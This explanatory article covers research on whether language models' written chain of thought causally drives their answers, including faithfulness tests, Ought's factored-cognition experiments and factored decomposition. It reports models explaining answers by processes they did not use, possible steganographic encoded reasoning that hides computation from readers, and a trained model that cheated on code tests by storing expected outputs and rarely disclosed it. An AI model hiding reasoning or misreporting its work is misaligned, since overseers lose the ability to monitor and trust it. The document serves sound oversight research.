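# AI systems designed so that the answer depends on the written reasoning

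## When an explanation is part of the computation and when it is not

A large language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. This written reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), raises accuracy on many multi-step problems. People also read it to learn how the model reached its answer, but it can mislead them, because a model can produce an answer through one process and describe a different process in its explanation. Some researchers therefore design systems in which the written reasoning is causally necessary, meaning that the system could not have reached the answer without it.

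In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that about a quarter explicitly present it as an interpretability technique, a way of finding out how a model works inside. They argue that current written reasoning cannot reliably serve this purpose without further checks.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it passes its input through its network once, from the first layer to the last, which is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to its input and does another forward pass to produce the next one. The text available to the network at any moment is its context. A call is one separate run of a model on the text it is given. Two calls share only what someone copies from one into the other.

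Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, does a lot of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. Writing helps because a result from the last layers can get back to the first layers only as a token, which enters the next forward pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Opaque serial depth is their measure of how long a chain can be and still fit inside the network.

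The sum 36 + 59 is short enough. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got there, the model describes the schoolbook method: 6 plus 9 is 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. The arithmetic is correct, but the model did not do the sum that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, and had to learn to do them without any such help. (The company also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.)

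In this example the explanation comes after the answer. Putting it first would not show that the answer depends on it, because a model that can compute 95 in one forward pass can still write out the carrying before writing 95. Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model produced the answer, and whether it comes before or after the answer is no evidence of that.

### Question, reasoning and answer

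Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the situation as three nodes: the question, the written reasoning and the answer. One route runs from the question through the reasoning to the answer, and another runs directly from the question to the answer. In the sum above, the model gets its answer entirely by the direct route. This route is always available in an ordinary call, because the question is still in the context when the model writes its answer.

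They use the picture to define three properties. Write Q for the question, R for the reasoning and A for the answer.

- The reasoning is *sufficient* if it settles the answer for a reader who has nothing else. In symbols, H(A | R), the uncertainty that remains about A once R is known, is low.
- It is *complete* if the question adds almost nothing about the answer once the reader has the reasoning: I(Q; A | R) ≈ 0, where I stands for shared information.
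- It is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing R changes A. A transcript cannot show this. Someone has to alter the text and watch what happens.

A text can have one of these properties and lack another. The carrying steps for 36 + 59 are sufficient, since anyone can read off 95 from them, but not necessary. A text can also be necessary but incomplete, as when a model needs it to work through a long problem but doesn't mention that a hint in the question influenced its final choice.

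"Necessary" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Jia and colleagues call the text necessary if changing it changes the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, call it necessary only if the model would have less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without any written reasoning. A designer who wants to prevent the model from bypassing the text needs something like the stronger sense, because a text can influence the answer even when the model could reach that answer without it.

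Even an explanation that is part of the computation in the strict sense can leave out factors that affected the answer. Bürger and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-8B a hard task, choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a list of patient attributes, and kept the cases in which it could not find the right diagnosis without writing. They then deleted one attribute at a time and sampled the answers again. If the model is right with probability p₁ when the attribute is there and p₀ when it is missing, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the right answers depend on that attribute. With probabilities of 50% and 40%, for example, that is at least a fifth. On average, at least 19% of the right answers depended on the patient's sex, and at least 24% on an attribute labelled "query on thyroxine". The written reasoning almost never used either as a reason. These are small models on harmless tasks, and the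 measure assumes that an attribute with a sizeable effect counts as a key factor. But because the model needed to write to find the right diagnosis, it is hard to dismiss the omission as a flaw in an explanation made up after the fact.

Written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer may also be unreadable. The scoring guide in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage because reasoning in a language other than the user's can score zero for legibility and still contain every step the model needed.

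### Three ways around the text

A bypass is any route by which information affects the answer without appearing in readable form in the written reasoning. Three bypasses matter for the design of these systems.

If the model can see the question when it writes the answer, it can ignore the written reasoning and answer the question directly. This is the simplest way for the answer to bypass the reasoning, and withholding the question from the call that writes the answer prevents it.

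Withholding the question does not prevent a model from reasoning without writing it down. The model may carry out several dependent steps within its layers and write only the result, or write different steps that lead to the same result. The more computation a network can do between one written token and the next, the less its answer has to depend on the text.

The text can also carry hidden content through steganography, the practice of hiding information in text that appears to be about something else. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues raised the possibility of "encoded reasoning", in which punctuation or word choice might help the model reach its answer in a way that no human reader would notice. The answer would then depend on the text, but the text would still mislead the reader about how the model reached it.

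Written reasoning can also carry a milder influence without any code. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, held it fixed, and added the sex to the question only at the point where the answer settled. This produced about 7% of the full effect, and the same procedure for the thyroxine attribute produced about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through changes in what the model wrote, so cutting the direct arrow from the question to the answer would not have removed it.

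### Cutting the text short and inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues also set out the two tests that most later work builds on, using the example of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, then that this equals 120, then that the answer is 120. In the truncation test, the experimenter keeps only the first line and asks for the answer at once. If the model still answers 120, it did not need the missing lines. In the error-insertion test, the experimenter changes the second line to say that the product is 100 and lets the model continue. If the model answers 100, it followed the text, and if it answers 120, it ignored or repaired the error.

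Truncation tests whether the model can reach its answer without the full text, and insertion tests whether its answer follows the text. On a 175-billion-parameter model, the 2023 results varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time for algebra word problems. Greater dependence on the reasoning did not always come with a greater gain in accuracy. A set of logic questions showed the second-highest dependence, after the algebra, but the reasoning improved accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

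The texts in that study averaged four sentences, far shorter than what current models write. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the truncation test on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They measured how quickly the forced early answers came to match the final one and how quickly an outside model could identify the answer from the same text. On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the gap between the two rates was 0.505 for DeepSeek-R1, which often had its final answer from the start but kept writing as though it were still deliberating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 0.010, so the answer took shape about as fast as the text revealed it. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast, with gaps of 0.334 and 0.185.

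How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also varies within a single text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence, looking only at cases where writing had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the text for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In tests of gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers before that sentence, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it, although the later text often contained what looked like careful rechecking. In any truncation test, an early answer shows only that the model could finish from that point, and it may have done the remaining work without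 writing it down.

Jia and Mu (2026) report the largest set of error-insertion measurements in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows the share of cases that ended in a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
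|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the text matters more as the questions get harder for the model. The type of error explains little of this, since the same changes to numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of school problems and 64.5% of multi-step arithmetic problems. The figure for hard reasoning is less certain, because it fell from 44% to 24% in a random sample that two people labelled by hand, though this was still above the other two sets. The third model, which had special training in reasoning, resisted inserted errors almost everywhere. It may have ignored its text, or it may have read the wrong steps and corrected them. Jia and Mu add that even a model that ignores its text may have written a true account of what it did internally.

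In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a further weakness of both tests. Deleting a step removes information, and inserting an error adds false information. The answer may change because the model reacted to the altered information, whether or not it had relied on the original reasoning. The researchers prefer to shuffle the steps without changing their content.

In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) intervened inside the network. They ran a model with and without written reasoning, then replaced its internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning. They measured how much more this lowered the probability of the answer than the same replacement at other tokens did. A score of 0 means the reasoning tokens had no special influence, and 1 means they had all of it. Both factual questions scored 0,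 three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56, and three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13. This pilot used only eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters, so it cannot establish a general rate. A further run on ten factual questions also gave scores near 0, but it adds little because its prompts contained only the cue to think step by step, without any reasoning. The contrast between recall and multi-step problems is believable mainly because Boppana and colleagues found it in models hundreds of times larger.

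### Training for faithfulness and building for necessity

One response to these findings is to train the model to rely on its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues gave a small Gemma model an extra reward when shuffling its reasoning steps made its answer less likely. They then planted hints in questions. When a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged it 34.0% of the time, which is better than the 20.2% for the best competing method but still a minority of cases. Rewards based on truncation or inserted errors did worse, and led models to write less informative reasoning with less self-correction.

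Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one of their methods, only the reasoning tokens directly shape the update to the network. They tested their methods on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right three times in four. Ordinary training taught the model to copy the hint and seldom mention it, while their methods made it mention the hint much more often. In a code-repair task, the model learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests. It almost never disclosed this under ordinary training. Three of their four methods led it to disclose the cheating, though it continued to cheat. The trained model still has the question in its context and can still answer from it directly, without relying on the written reasoning, but training makes it less likely to do so.

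Designers can make the answer depend on the written reasoning by changing what each model call receives. If the call that writes the answer receives the written steps but not the question, the question can affect the answer only through those steps, whatever the model's training encouraged. Factored decomposition, in which a model splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate call, applies part of this idea.

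The choice of task can also make the written reasoning necessary. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves this for maximally serial tasks, roughly those that consist of one long chain of dependent steps. On these tasks, replacing a transformer's reasoning with any text produced without reading it lowers accuracy to the task's ceiling, the limit on what the transformer can reach without its own chain. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained, so any accuracy above the ceiling depends on the content of the text. The theorem does not guarantee that a person could read that content, and it does not cover easier tasks. On an easier task, a model that writes notes for a separate answering call may have solved the whole problem before writing the first word. The notes would then pass the answer to the next call, but the steps written around it would have played no part in finding it.

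## People solving a problem in parts without seeing the whole

A designer can make it harder to solve a problem without writing down the reasoning by never showing any one worker the whole problem. Each worker receives a small piece, along with any text other workers have written for them, and the answer comes from combining the pieces. This is called factored cognition, and the workers can be people. In 2018, when language models were still too weak for the task, a research group called Ought began testing whether people could split up hard problems this way.

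Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought as a nonprofit. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $525,000. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose thought experiment inspired Ought's work, also gave it an early grant.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

In 2016, Christiano described a thought experiment in which a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude with unlimited help in thinking.

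Ought replaced the copies with different people and gave each only a short time, such as fifteen minutes. Each worker gets one question and can take notes, ask subquestions and write a reply. A different worker answers each subquestion, without seeing the question it came from. Suppose the question is 36 × 59. The first worker asks for 30 × 59 and 6 × 59, gets back 1,770 and 354, and replies 2,124. The worker who multiplied 6 by 59 never saw the number 36, and may have passed 6 × 50 and 6 × 9 on to two others.

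Because the workers share nothing else, everything that matters has to go into the messages. If a fact or a doubt that occurs to one worker is to affect another, somebody has to write it down. A worker can still think silently for fifteen minutes, but nobody can build up an unwritten understanding of the problem over days, as a person working alone would. (A book is too long to put into a question, so workers can also pass each other references to long texts and open them piece by piece.)

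The first worker sees the original question, and only the time limit stops them from ignoring the replies and answering it directly. The messages are therefore necessary only when the question is too hard to answer in the time allowed.

The number of workers grows quickly. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the first worker needs 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 people. Christiano's plan was to train a model to imitate the answers of a small tree, use that model as the worker in a new tree, and repeat. The trained model would give the tree's answers without writing the messages, so its answers would no longer depend on written reasoning. Ought studied how to split questions and left out the training.

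### Programming in ten-minute turns

The simplest test was a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. It ran from September to November 2018. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the easier problems is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not seen the earlier work, took over the document and the editor. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer.

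The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, but they put in only 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five players. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind, and many chains stopped before one person would have finished. On one problem the players missed the exact answer by a hundred-millionth. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, and they did not run a controlled comparison.

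The longest chain, in which 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem, is stronger evidence of a difficulty. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the last player. Finding it required understanding both the problem and a fairly large program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

Players also put a lot of work into reading. In a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it sometimes took the whole turn. Players began to tag and cross out notes so that the next players would know what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy up. The commenter made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense by itself. For example, in a problem about prime numbers, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number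 is prime, which a newcomer could program without understanding the rest.

Every relay player could read the original problem and all the notes, so the experiment tested working for a short time more than seeing only part of the problem. To limit what participants see, Ought built Mosaic, software that shows a participant one question from a tree of questions and hides the others. Ought (2018) reports seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, many of them from AI research organisations. It called the sessions exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against the idea.

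### Judging an argument one step at a time

By late 2019, Ought had participants checking an expert's finished argument in parts, rather than solving problems in parts. This gave Ought a result it could score, which it published in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

In Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

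The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Each judge read a few hundred characters, while a review might run to 5,000. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

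Ought compared this with two simpler arrangements. In one, judges saw only the claim, and in the other they saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

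Rejecting every claim would have given 51% accuracy. When Ought asked people to guess from the claim alone, they were right for 20 of 51 claims, so people could not reliably judge a claim without more information.

The 69% accuracy is less reliable than it looks because judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depends on how their estimates are combined. Ought chose the rule for each row after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims. The best rule for the full arguments came close to letting the most sceptical judge decide. With a more ordinary rule, which required the median estimate to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and picked ones that suited an argument of this size.

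The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that splitting an argument into more steps helped. But the experiment suggests that people who see only parts of an argument can sometimes tell whether it is sound.

### From people to language models

Three years later Ought applied the scheme to a language model. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to answer questions about scientific papers. They were developing Elicit, a research assistant that helps people review the literature.

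By then Ought had a clear reason for withholding the larger context from each call. It wanted reasoning that was complete, readable by people, and causally responsible for the conclusion, and a call cannot make hidden use of context it was not given. Reppert and colleagues note that ordinary written reasoning offers no such assurance.

Their method starts with a simple program made of a few calls. The developer runs it on questions with known answers and looks through a record of every call's inputs and outputs. When an answer is wrong, the record shows which call failed. The developer then rewrites that call or splits it into smaller ones, and tries again.

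One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo. In the starting program, a ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. The improved program asked about each paragraph in a separate call, then combined the replies with a fixed rule. If any paragraph indicated there was no placebo, the answer was no placebo. Otherwise, the answer was a placebo if any paragraph indicated one. A second branch of the program imitated a human reader by listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any of them looked like a placebo group.

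The table shows accuracy on papers that the developers had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers checked | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper describe? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
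| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Splitting accounts for only part of these large gains. In the last two rows, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy to 61% and 55%, and the rest came from adding worked examples to the prompt. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the first task, but only 10% on describing the placebo. Reppert and colleagues say that their programs mostly helped the model make use of long papers. The model could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and it did worse on the placebo questions when given as much of the paper as would fit. Later models can read a whole paper at once, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much splitting helps or hurts now.

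The records provide more evidence about causal necessity. When asked how well participants kept to the treatment, the starting program wrongly replied "not mentioned" 51 times. In all 51 cases, the paper contained the answer but the paragraph the program had received did not, and the call that wrote the answer could not get the missing text.

The records also showed which parts of a program mattered. Nearly all of the improvement in detecting placebos came from the paragraph-by-paragraph calls. The branch that imitated a human reader added almost nothing, though it might have seemed central to the reasoning in a single long explanation. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also flagged that participants might have known which group they were in, and returned "unclear".

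This visibility does not extend inside each call. In the calls that judged a paragraph, the model wrote some reasoning before its verdict, but nothing in the design ensured that the verdict depended on that reasoning. The model can also draw on what it learned in training. The prompt for the starting program included the paper's title, which might be enough for a model that already knows a famous trial to answer from memory.

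Reppert and colleagues thought that models trained only on final results would eventually overtake this approach by a wide margin unless developers had much better tools for building and repairing its programs.

### Understanding that does not fit into messages

Critics doubt that people can put enough of what they know into messages. A good translator, for example, has a feel for the language that she could not write down, and workers who each see only one phrase of a sentence cannot apply that feel to the whole sentence. Some knowledge also takes more time to acquire than any worker is given. A student who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has spent weeks on easier ones. In engineering, team members often need overlapping knowledge, because the best fix for a problem in one component may be a change to another.

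One reply is that a large enough tree of workers can carry out any algorithm, so if the workers fail at a task, nobody has found the right way to split it. Workers could translate without a feel for the language by computing the meaning of every phrase from the meanings of its parts. This would take an enormous number of steps, which is one reason Christiano wanted trained models to replace whole branches of the tree. Critics answer that each message would be readable, but no worker would understand the whole procedure. An outside reader with the full record is better placed to understand it than the workers, if the record is short enough to read.

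Ought's experiments support part of the objection. The faulty line in the relay remained because finding it required understanding the whole program. In the argument experiment, one expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists, using quotations from a review that described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review suggest that they are adults and mention that one is a college graduate, but these hints were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

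True claims had the same problem. Ought examined 12 true claims that its judges had wrongly rejected, and in six of them the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. In one case, a reviewer showed his approval of a film by spending a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine endures. No single sentence praises the film, so no short quotation could prove that he liked it. Ought expected larger arguments to work better in such cases but had not tried them.

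Reppert and colleagues tried to restore missing context by adding a model call that inserted explanations from earlier in the paper, in square brackets, into each selected paragraph. Accuracy rose from 55% to 65% at naming the experiments. It fell from 78% to 75% at naming the groups and from 61% to 54% on how well participants kept to the treatment, because those passages mostly made sense already and the additions distracted the model.

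These failures may overstate the problem for language models. The relay players were strangers who had to invent their conventions as they went. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, and a designer can give them all the same method for passing on notes. That would help with messy documents, but not with evidence that loses its meaning when split up.

### Flaws spread over many steps

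A reader may also fail to find an error even when all the reasoning is on the page. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*. They were testing debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters break their arguments into subclaims, and the debate moves from one disputed subclaim to the next until it reaches something the judge can decide. In these tests, people debated physics problems, and the debater with the wrong answer could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

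They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without knowing roughly where the factors lie. The dishonest debater then splits each statement into statements about narrower ranges, nearly all of them true. If m of an argument's N steps are wrong, a judge who checks k steps at random finds an error with a probability of about km/N, as long as km/N is small. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks a thousand steps has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

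Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because a search for factors looks so different from an ordinary proof. The arguments about physics were harder to recognise. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything, without ever needing to know where the error is.

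Judges cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that had each reached around 30 steps with less than half written. The honest debater may also know only from experience that the answer is wrong, and that kind of knowledge is the hardest to turn into steps a layperson can check.

The most direct remedy is to check every step. Barnes and Christiano accept that this works when there is enough computing power to write out and examine the whole argument. They also trust arguments so robust that only many errors together could overturn them, but they doubt that most important decisions have arguments of either kind. A more hopeful reply is that few errors can be divided as finely as the search for a prime factor, so in most subjects a false argument would have to contain a step that looks wrong. But Barnes and Christiano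 believed they could build false arguments without such a step for all the physics questions they studied, though they were deliberately trying to. Workers who want the right answer have no reason to hide an error, so the danger is greatest for models rewarded in training for being convincing.

In Ought's argument experiment, judges examined every step of the arguments and still accepted some false claims. Ought analyzed nine of these claims, and in eight the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but it was the film's artistic treatment of history that had pleased the reviewer. The gap was in a single step, and the second expert could not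 point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review. The experiment provides little evidence about errors hidden by an argument's length, since its arguments averaged about four steps.

When every step must pass, longer sound arguments are also more likely to be rejected. If judges approve a sound step 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument of 50 steps passes only about 8% of the time.

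## Subquestions answered in separate calls

Ought's programs for reading papers limited the text each call could see, but their developers mainly measured whether the answers got better. They did not test whether splitting a question makes a model's answer depend more on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. Anthropic, where nearly all of the researchers worked, has long since replaced that model with much stronger ones, but this is still the founding experiment on the design because it compares one model with and without separate calls on the same questions.

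### What each call sees

The method, factored decomposition, has three stages. One of the paper's questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, with "yes" and "no" as the choices.

In the decomposition stage, the model reads the question and the choices in one call and writes a list of subquestions. Its instructions say that someone else will answer each subquestion without seeing the original problem, so each must make sense by itself. In this example, the subquestions are when The Shins formed and when Paramore formed.

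In the answering stage, each subquestion goes to a new call. One call contains general instructions, a few worked examples and the question of when The Shins formed, and the model answers 1996. Another contains the same instructions and the question about Paramore, and the model answers 2004. Neither call shows that the two bands are being compared. If a subquestion lacks necessary context, the model should answer "Unknown", as in the worked example "What is the dog's name?"

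The model then reads these answers alongside the original question and decides whether more subquestions are needed, which matters when one subquestion depends on the answer to another. In another example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the question is whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. One subquestion is what type of animal Scooby-Doo is. The answer is a Great Dane, so the next subquestion is how big an average Great Dane is.

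In the recomposition stage, the model receives the original question, the choices, and the subquestions with their answers in a final call. In the example of the two bands, it picks "yes". It writes only the letter of its choice, so it compares 1996 with 2004 internally, without writing the comparison down.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary written reasoning and with decomposition within one context. In the latter, the model writes the subquestions and answers in a single call and sees the original question throughout. In the example about The Shins, the two kinds of decomposition produced identical subquestions and answers. A reader could not tell from the texts that the model saw the full question when it wrote "1996" in only one of the two cases.

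### Results on 1,200 questions

The researchers drew 300 questions at random from each of four multiple-choice tests. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers topics that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. All the methods in the table below used worked examples based on the same 14 questions, which the researchers had first picked with factored decomposition in mind.

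The researchers used two tests from Lanham and colleagues, truncating the written reasoning and inserting errors into it. In another test, the user said that a particular wrong choice seemed correct and asked what the model thought. If this lowers accuracy and the written reasoning never mentions the user's suggestion, something outside that reasoning has influenced the answer. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion.

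| | Immediate answer | Ordinary written reasoning | Decomposition within one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher if the model needs more of the text) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

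In factored decomposition, unlike in ordinary reasoning, the model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each one in a separate call. Decomposition within one context keeps the question-and-answer format without the separate calls, so comparing it with the other two methods helps show how much the format and the separate calls each contribute.

Most of the added sensitivity to errors came with the decomposition format. Decomposition within one context, which hides nothing from the model, raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 points, and separate calls added another 4.9. The prompt may account for some of those 4.9 points. In factored decomposition, the prompt for the last call includes an instruction to defer to the subanswers on all matters and describes them as definitely correct. The other methods have no such instruction.

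The errors were also not quite comparable. In ordinary reasoning, the researchers had a model alter a randomly chosen step, which might have been a passing remark. In the decomposed texts, the altered step was always the answer to a subquestion, which is more likely to matter.

The separate calls made more difference in the other two tests. They account for nearly all of the rise in the truncation score, and they cut the effect of a wrong suggestion from 29.1 points to 9.2. In a single context, the model can see the user's suggestion while it writes every subanswer. The separate call that dates The Shins doesn't include the suggestion, so the suggestion cannot bias that subanswer.

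Ordinary reasoning made the model more open to suggestion than answering immediately did. Factored decomposition was also the most accurate method when the user was wrong, at 72.6%, compared with 64.7% for ordinary reasoning and 56.5% for decomposition within one context. These percentages were calculated by subtracting the losses from the accuracy figures.

In another test, the correct choice in all the worked examples was "A", which might bias the model towards "A". Ordinary reasoning lost 1.2 points and decomposition within one context lost 2.8. Factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. These differences are too small to favour any method. The paper's summary table reports an average loss of 3.6 points for factored decomposition across this test and the suggestion test, which makes the remaining effect of a wrong suggestion look smaller than it was.

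### The accuracy lost by splitting

Factored decomposition scored 4.2 percentage points below ordinary reasoning, or about 50 fewer correct answers in 1,200 questions. Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered the score by only 0.4 points, and it fell by the other 3.8 when separate calls answered the subquestions.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe several failures that could explain this, but they do not count how often each occurred. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own. When that subquestion could not be answered, the model sometimes repeated it instead of adding the missing context. In other cases the subanswers supported more than one of the choices, and the last call picked one without an explanation.

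To prevent the first of these failures, the instructions forbid phrases such as "the teacher" unless the subquestion explains who the teacher is, and they tell the model to quote whole passages where necessary. But a subquestion that quotes a whole passage also includes anything in it that might bias the answer, so adding context makes the separate call less isolated.

The loss in accuracy was similar across the four tests, ranging from 3.4 points on TruthfulQA to 5.3 on OpenBookQA. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% for answering at once. Its elementary science questions often need one fact and little reasoning, so splitting them brings more risk of confusion than benefit. On HotpotQA, where the questions need several facts, factored decomposition scored 83.0%, compared with 77.0% for answering at once.

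Splitting a question also takes more calls. The question about The Shins needs five: one to write the subquestions, two to answer them, one to decide that the answers are enough, and one to choose the final answer.

Some tasks become easier when someone splits them well. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested a model with half a billion parameters on tasks that required it to write an operation in a fixed format. When the model had to write the whole operation, it often failed to produce a valid one. When an ordinary program filled in much of the operation and left the model a smaller question, its accuracy rose from 5% to 91% on one task and from 0% to 85% on another. But naming an unlabelled shape from its description did not split into parts, and stronger models continued to do better on that task. The gains came on tasks that a programmer already knew how to divide, whereas in factored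 decomposition the model has to work out how to divide each new question.

### Routes through the first and last calls

In factored decomposition, only the calls that answer the subquestions run without the original question. The call that writes the subquestions and the call that chooses the final answer both receive the full question, including any opinion the user expressed.

The model can therefore ignore the subanswers in the last call and answer directly. On these tests it often could have answered correctly that way, since it got 79.7% right without any written reasoning, only 2.1 points less than with factored decomposition. Few of these questions could require written reasoning in the strict sense Bürger and colleagues use, because the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions offer only two choices and a guess is right half the time.

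In one of the paper's samples, the answer from the last call does not follow from the subanswers. The question asked when to watch out for vampires, and the choices included at night, in dark places and during the full moon. According to the subanswers, vampires are active at night, and the last subanswer gives the time to watch out as "During a new moon". In the last call, the model chose dark places, which no subanswer mentions. Someone reading the subanswers could not have predicted this choice or explained it afterwards.

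The error-insertion results are also consistent with the model sometimes bypassing its written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered texts contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. They conclude that the test understates how much the model relies on its text, because the remaining errors gave it little reason to change its answer. But under factored decomposition, the answer changed in only 33.6% of cases. If two-thirds of the errors were also serious in those cases, the model kept its answer in at least about half of the cases where the error should have changed it.

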